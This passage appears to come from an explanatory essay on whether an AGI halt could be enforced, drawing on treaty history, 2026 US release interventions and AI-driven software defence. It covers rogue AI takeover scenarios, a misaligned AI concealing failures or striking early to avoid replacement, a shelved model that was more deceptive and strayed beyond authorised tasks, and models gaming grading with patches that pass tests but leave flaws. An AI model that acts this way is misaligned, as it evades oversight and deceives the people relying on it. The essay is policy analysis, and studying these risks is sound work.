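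The Montreal Protocol could also survive cheating more easily than a pause in AI could. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. It took about six years to expose the violation, even though CFCs drift around the world and anyone can measure them in the air. In Gan's model of a pause in AI, governments have at most a year to expose a violation.

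### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiations on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control have gone much more slowly. States first agreed to discuss these weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN Secretary-General wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but in March the chair of the talks said this deadline would realistically be missed, ThePrint reported.

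On 21 November the talks ended with a pledge to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel, all major weapons producers, opposed this, and the final text left the question open, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

There was little progress because the countries that would have to give up the most didn't want to, and the forum works by consensus. Public awareness had little to do with it, since almost everyone understands why a killer robot is frightening. An agreement on AGI would be easier in one way, because it could begin with only two countries. But one of them is the United States, and both would be giving up something more valuable than a type of weapon.

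Countries can also abandon restraint. ThePrint mentions that European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia. A country that renounced AGI in a calm period might similarly change its mind if a neighbour became more dangerous.

### What the public says it wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be developed safely. Well over 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Biden adviser Susan Rice.

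The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A campaigning organisation may word its questions to favour its own position, but Gallup got a similar answer to a milder question in 2025, when 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

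This support has not yet produced a halt. In March 2023, an earlier open letter from the institute asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. A year later the state passed a weaker law that required such developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but allowed them to continue training.

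One explanation is that people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. Many also don't expect AI to become very powerful soon. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the American public for *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. People who think superintelligence is remote have little reason to vote on it, so their opinions might have more influence if they came to expect it sooner.

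It's unclear what message would move them. Semafor likened Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed, and asked whether a hopeful message about prosperity would work better than fear. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, replied that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. The plan promises enormous economic growth, so supporters could try either message.

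### Have American rules slowed development?

The US government intervened in AI releases several times in 2026. A June executive order set up a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has one in practice.

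Companies have also held models back themselves. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was real restraint, but OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

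| Measure | Effect on release | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government access up to 30 days early | None |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Unavailable for 19 days | None |
| Government request on GPT-5.6 | Limited at first | None |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Successor released in November | None announced |

All four measures therefore affected who could use a finished model, and when. A fixed delay does little to slow development, because a company can train its next model while it waits. If every release comes 30 days late, the gap between releases stays the same. The company may also use an unreleased model internally, including to do AI research. Delays can still reduce revenue, and fixing a failed model leaves fewer people free to build the next one, but these effects are small compared with the effect of a cap on training.

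The interventions do support part of Critch's prediction. The government showed that it could take a leading company's best models off the market without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. Using export law to stop an American company from training a model at home would be harder, because that law governs what crosses borders or reaches foreign nationals.

The president's position has also kept changing. In September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form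 of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

A president who can change position this quickly might adopt a halt after seeing persuasive evidence, and might abandon it just as fast. Policy on virus research suggests that other presidents could reverse course too. Administrations announced five different policies on it between 2014 and 2026, about three years apart on average. At that rate, a ten-year halt that relied on executive decisions would have to last through about three changes of policy. A statute would be harder to reverse than an executive decision, but it would also be much harder to pass.

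### Would a serious accident change this?

Some people doubt that warnings will bring about a halt but think a disaster might. In the discussion of gain-of-function research, one commenter argued that societies had slowed biotechnology to the degree AI would require only because the Second World War made eugenics taboo. On this view, lasting restraint requires a huge number of deaths first. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample, because governments acted on a measured danger before it had caused mass casualties. However, they had cheap substitutes for the chemicals they restricted.

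AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to show whether one would bring about a halt, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Nuclear power is a useful case because many countries reacted to the same accidents. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors, and shut the last three in 2023. Japan shut down its whole fleet but began restarting reactors in 2015. China stopped approving new plants for over a year, then resumed the largest construction programme in the world. Global nuclear generation reached a record high in 2024.

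The accident thus led to lasting restraint in one country and a temporary pause in another, while the industry recovered. This was tolerable for nuclear power, because a reactor in China doesn't endanger Germany very much. The same result would be useless for AGI if the countries that carried on could build it.

Drug regulation is a more encouraging example. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies before manufacturers withdrew it in 1961 and 1962. In October 1962 the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and the requirement is still in force. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on reform since 1959, but his bill stalled until the disaster won it enough votes to pass. An existing agency could enforce the new law.

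A simple model illustrates the advantage of having a bill ready. Suppose the chance of passing a strong law is *h* per month just after an accident, and this rate halves every *H* months as attention fades. The chance that the law ever passes is then 1 − e^(−*hH*/ln 2). If *h* is 5% and attention halves every six months, the chance is 35%. If having a draft ready raises *h* to 15%, the chance is 73%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who expect an accident might work on treaties and bills that have no chance of passing today. One commenter on Critch's essay made a similar point about COVID-19, arguing that the shock changed officials' priorities without making them wiser, and that anyone who had already prepared vaccine trials and factories could have won approval much more easily.

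Drug law still does less than a halt would require, because it controls the sale of a product. An AI could cause a catastrophe during training or inside the company, before the developer tried to sell it.

Governments may also fail to learn the right lesson from an AI accident. It would have to be serious enough to alarm them but mild enough for people to survive, and its cause would have to be clear. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and the cause of an AI accident could also be disputed if the company blamed a careless customer or a hacker. If people misused an AI that was obeying orders, governments might tighten the rules for users without restricting the development of stronger models. Wentworth warns that AI's worst problems are hard to notice, and an AI that wanted power and understood how people would react might avoid any visible failure until they could no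 longer stop it.

Even a clear warning could make matters worse if one government saw it mainly as proof of how powerful AI had become. Germany and China drew different lessons from Fukushima, but each could act on its own. A halt to AGI would require the United States and China to draw the same lesson at roughly the same time.

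## Could better defences make it unnecessary to deny others AGI?

Strong enough defences would prevent a dangerous AI from doing irreparable harm even if someone built one. Inspectors would not have to find every hidden chip, and nobody would have to stop every careless company.

The defences would have to work repeatedly. Suppose ten rogue AIs a year attempt a catastrophe, and defenders have an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of ten safe years is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Stopping 99.9% of attempts would raise it to about 90%, but so would keeping the 99% defences and cutting attempts to one a year. Only extremely good defences could therefore replace limits on who can build AGI, though weaker ones could still make imperfect limits sufficient.

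### Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI on human feedback, made a well-known case for relying on many ordinary improvements. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepted much of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that it would be hard to get the world not to build it. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ways without any one of them being decisive:

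- They could speed up alignment research.
- They could demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is.
- They could help laboratories to negotiate and enforce agreements with each other.
- They could use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would need in order to grow explosively.

Free energy is a physics term for energy available to do work, but here it means unused opportunities, such as insecure computers that an AI could take over or profitable work that nobody has automated. Suppose a rogue AI starts with a thousandth of the resources that everyone else's AIs control, and doubles its resources every month. If the others' resources stay constant, it catches up in ten months. If theirs double every two months, it takes twenty months, and if theirs also double every month, it never catches up.

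Relying on better defences works only if aligned AI is about as capable as unaligned AI. Christiano wanted aligned AIs that could run factories, write software and manage armed forces nearly as well as unaligned ones. Most of humanity could then defend itself against a smaller group that used unaligned AI without restraint.

Christiano agreed with the objection that a laboratory able to carry out a pivotal act could dictate everything else, and he preferred ordinary political influence. He admitted that persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival overall.

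Much of the disagreement depends on how suddenly AI improves. Christiano expected that before any AI could overwhelm humanity with exotic weapons, slightly weaker AIs would either have transformed research or killed people by more ordinary means. A new rogue AI would therefore appear in a world already full of capable AIs. But if one system could improve itself far beyond the others in a few weeks, even many weaker aligned AIs might not help. So far, rival companies have stayed within months of each other, which is consistent with Christiano's view, but that could change once AIs do most AI research.

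### Who would have to deploy the defences?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calls the choice facing a careful developer the "deployment problem". A company close to building extremely powerful AI might cause a disaster by rushing, but if it waits, someone less careful may get there first. A company that makes its own AI safe still has to decide what to do about everyone else's. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which one mine can kill all the runners.

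Careful actors might together be able to contain careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping that AI from causing a catastrophe. They would use safe AIs throughout the economy to find security holes, watch for dangerous projects, and compete with misaligned AIs for money and allies. Karnofsky doubts that commercial incentives would be enough to bring this about, because some developers would probably skip safety measures even if they added only 10% to the work of building a powerful AI.

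This approach conflicts with the halt in the MIRI draft. Karnofsky worries that if careful actors give up AI development, careless ones will end up with the stronger systems. A halt that bound everyone would avoid this, but it would also hold back the AIs meant to provide the defence.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act". It leaves open what the defence would look like and is less likely to start a political argument. It also makes clear that somebody must first align an AI powerful enough to run the defence. Kosoy is less optimistic than Christiano about this, and thinks that AI could improve quite suddenly if researchers discovered an ingredient that current systems lack. If making an AI safe also makes it much less capable, the defenders will be weaker than their opponents, and the world will have to rely more on governments to restrain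 unaligned AI.

### The AI immune system

Critch's "AI immune system" is a more concrete proposal. It would make the internet much more secure, including satellites and household devices, and add emitters that would disable a rogue AI's machines with electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can damage electronics.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch left most details of who would build what open, but one plausible division of the work is:

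| Part | Who might build it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure software and devices | Software companies and volunteers | Finding and fixing enough flaws |
| Detection of rogue AI | Cloud and network operators | Recognising it without being fooled |
| Pulse emitters | Arms manufacturers | Limiting damage to other equipment |
| Decisions to fire | Each government on its own territory | Countries that refuse to take part |

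The first part suits a pivotal process well, because a country that secures its own computers benefits even if others do nothing. The emitters suit it less well, because a rogue AI could move to a place without them.

Even a very accurate detector could raise false alarms. If it checked 10,000 data centres once a day and was wrong about one check in a million, it would wrongly flag a data centre three or four times a year. One commenter asked how the detector would distinguish a rogue AI from human hackers, a spy agency or security researchers looking for weaknesses. Asking people to confirm each alarm would prevent some mistakes, but it would give a real rogue AI more time to copy itself elsewhere.

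One commenter argued that engineers can already build machines that are effectively impossible to hack, in reply to the objection that a superhuman AI could hack the system. Such a machine runs code that nobody can change, accepts very little outside input, and may use three separate computers that compare their results.

That design would suit the emitter's trigger, but not a detector that has to process huge amounts of data from untrusted computers and accept frequent updates. An AI that deceived the detector wouldn't need to tamper with the trigger, and could even get the emitters to fire at its opponents.

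Governments could agree to use the emitters only on their own territory, so that none of them has to fire what is in effect a missile at another country. They would then have to persuade or force every country with enough computers to take part, which is much of what makes a treaty on chips difficult.

### Why might the defenders lose?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that widely available aligned AI might not protect the world from a rogue one. Attack may be easier than defence, and defenders have to obey the law and get people's consent, so aligned AIs could know exactly what would work and still not have permission to do it. A rogue AI could release a disease without asking anyone, while defenders would have to put air filters in other people's buildings and persuade billions of people to accept a vaccine. They might also have to shut down a data centre before its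 owner had broken any law.

Attack's advantage over defence depends on how many defences an attacker has to break. If a rogue AI could win by breaking any one of 20 vital systems, and each had an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be 36%. If it had to break five systems in a row, with even odds each time, its chance of winning would be 3%.

Karnofsky doubts that there are simple ways to destroy the world that only drastic measures could prevent. A few capable people do want to cause mass destruction, but none has managed anything on this scale. A misaligned AI might also hold back if it expected to lose. Even after a terrible attack, a fairly small number of survivors might be enough to defeat the AI if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones. Some writers add that a misaligned AI might attack too early because it expected its developers to replace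 it within months. A failed early attack would warn the defenders.

These replies make Byrnes's conclusion less certain but don't refute it. The historical record covers attackers with human abilities, most of whom lacked the skills of a large team of scientists. Karnofsky also assumes that aligned AIs would have a large head start in numbers, which depends on alignment taking fairly few resources. He considers Byrnes's scenario plausible but not the best default guess.

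One critic told Christiano that equally capable aligned AIs would not be enough if attackers had the advantage. Christiano replied that the world could first build protection against particular weapons, then use laws and treaties to restrict access to them, and eventually form stronger general agreements, perhaps even a world government. He expected the later stages to come only after the equivalent of decades or centuries of human thought, which fast AIs might complete in a few calendar years. On this view, defences would postpone the need for worldwide restrictions, and AI would help people design those restrictions.

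### What happened to software in 2026?

Karnofsky suggested that AI might become so good at finding and patching security holes that defenders would gain the advantage. Much of the improvement in finding holes has already happened. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), AI models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

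In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
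| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. (The rows are not a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms.)

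VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. It also finds that Anthropic's public ledger grew by almost 12,000 possible flaws between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", whereas the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may partly explain its harsh tone, but by either count far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

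Human attention is the main bottleneck. Anthropic has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report, and maintainers have to check many reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe real vulnerabilities and another six were of low severity (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

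Large companies seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported earlier in the year that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The public ledger leaves out fixes that Glasswing's partners make to their own products, so it probably understates how much defenders have gained.

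AI could also write the patches, but it was not yet reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Companies have since released stronger models, so AI-written patches may already be improving.

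The growing backlog has not led to a collapse in security. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the number of publicly recorded flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. Attackers have exploited a steady share of about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 670 to 1,400. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) similarly found that exploitations rose by almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

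Attackers seem to exploit few of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck knows of only two that have been exploited among the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. In July, a VulnCheck researcher said AI was so far helping people discover flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws more than ten years old put these defences under pressure. The flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Researchers had noticed worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that in 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

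The fixes came out on 21 October, but word had already leaked. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and says mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Some serious breaches still occurred. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and broke into a network with ties to the US government.

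By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because a successful defence and an exaggerated threat can have the same result.

The episode gives some support to Christiano. Defenders used AI to find the danger, and many separate organisations responded without a central authority. But it also illustrates Byrnes's point about consent. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and the PHP Foundation could not make the servers' owners update.

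### Would the same defences work outside software?

Software is in some ways an easy case for defenders. They can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, take a website offline for a day and restore lost data from a backup. They can also search a program for flaws and fix them before releasing it, which they can't do with the human immune system. Pandemics are harder to defend against because a vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and billions of injections, and deaths can't be reversed.

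Physical attacks take more preparation than software attacks. One flaw in PHP can expose most of the web within hours, but an army of drones requires factories, and a new disease requires laboratory equipment and biological materials. Police, customs officers and suppliers might notice these preparations. Defence against biological weapons might therefore include denying attackers certain materials, even if anyone could have AGI. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence against every such weapon is feasible, and good results in software defence do little to address that doubt.

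The share of flaws that attackers exploit today is also a poor guide to the share a rogue AI would exploit. Today's attackers are mostly criminals and spies, who want money or information and need the world to keep working. They leave most flaws alone because a few are enough. An AI that wanted to disable a whole country might use many more.

### Could people trust the defending AIs?

Christiano's alternative would put AI in charge of factories, software and parts of the armed forces. A rogue AI would have little room to grow if those AIs were aligned, but if they shared a hidden flaw, the defences would give them the means to take over.

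In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worried that training rewards AI models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His 2022 essay is consistent with this warning, because it described what aligned AIs could do and did not predict that companies would succeed in making them. But if he is right, developers have very little time to align the AIs his alternative depends on.

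Defences would also have to withstand AGIs that obey other people, because of the first-strike danger that *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes.

An AI that had learned to game its grading might also do defensive work badly without anyone noticing. Some of the patches that Mierczuk and colleagues examined passed the tests but left the underlying flaw in place. The models may not have done this deliberately. But if companies relied on similar AIs to repair most of the world's software, the same kind of hidden weakness could appear almost everywhere at once.
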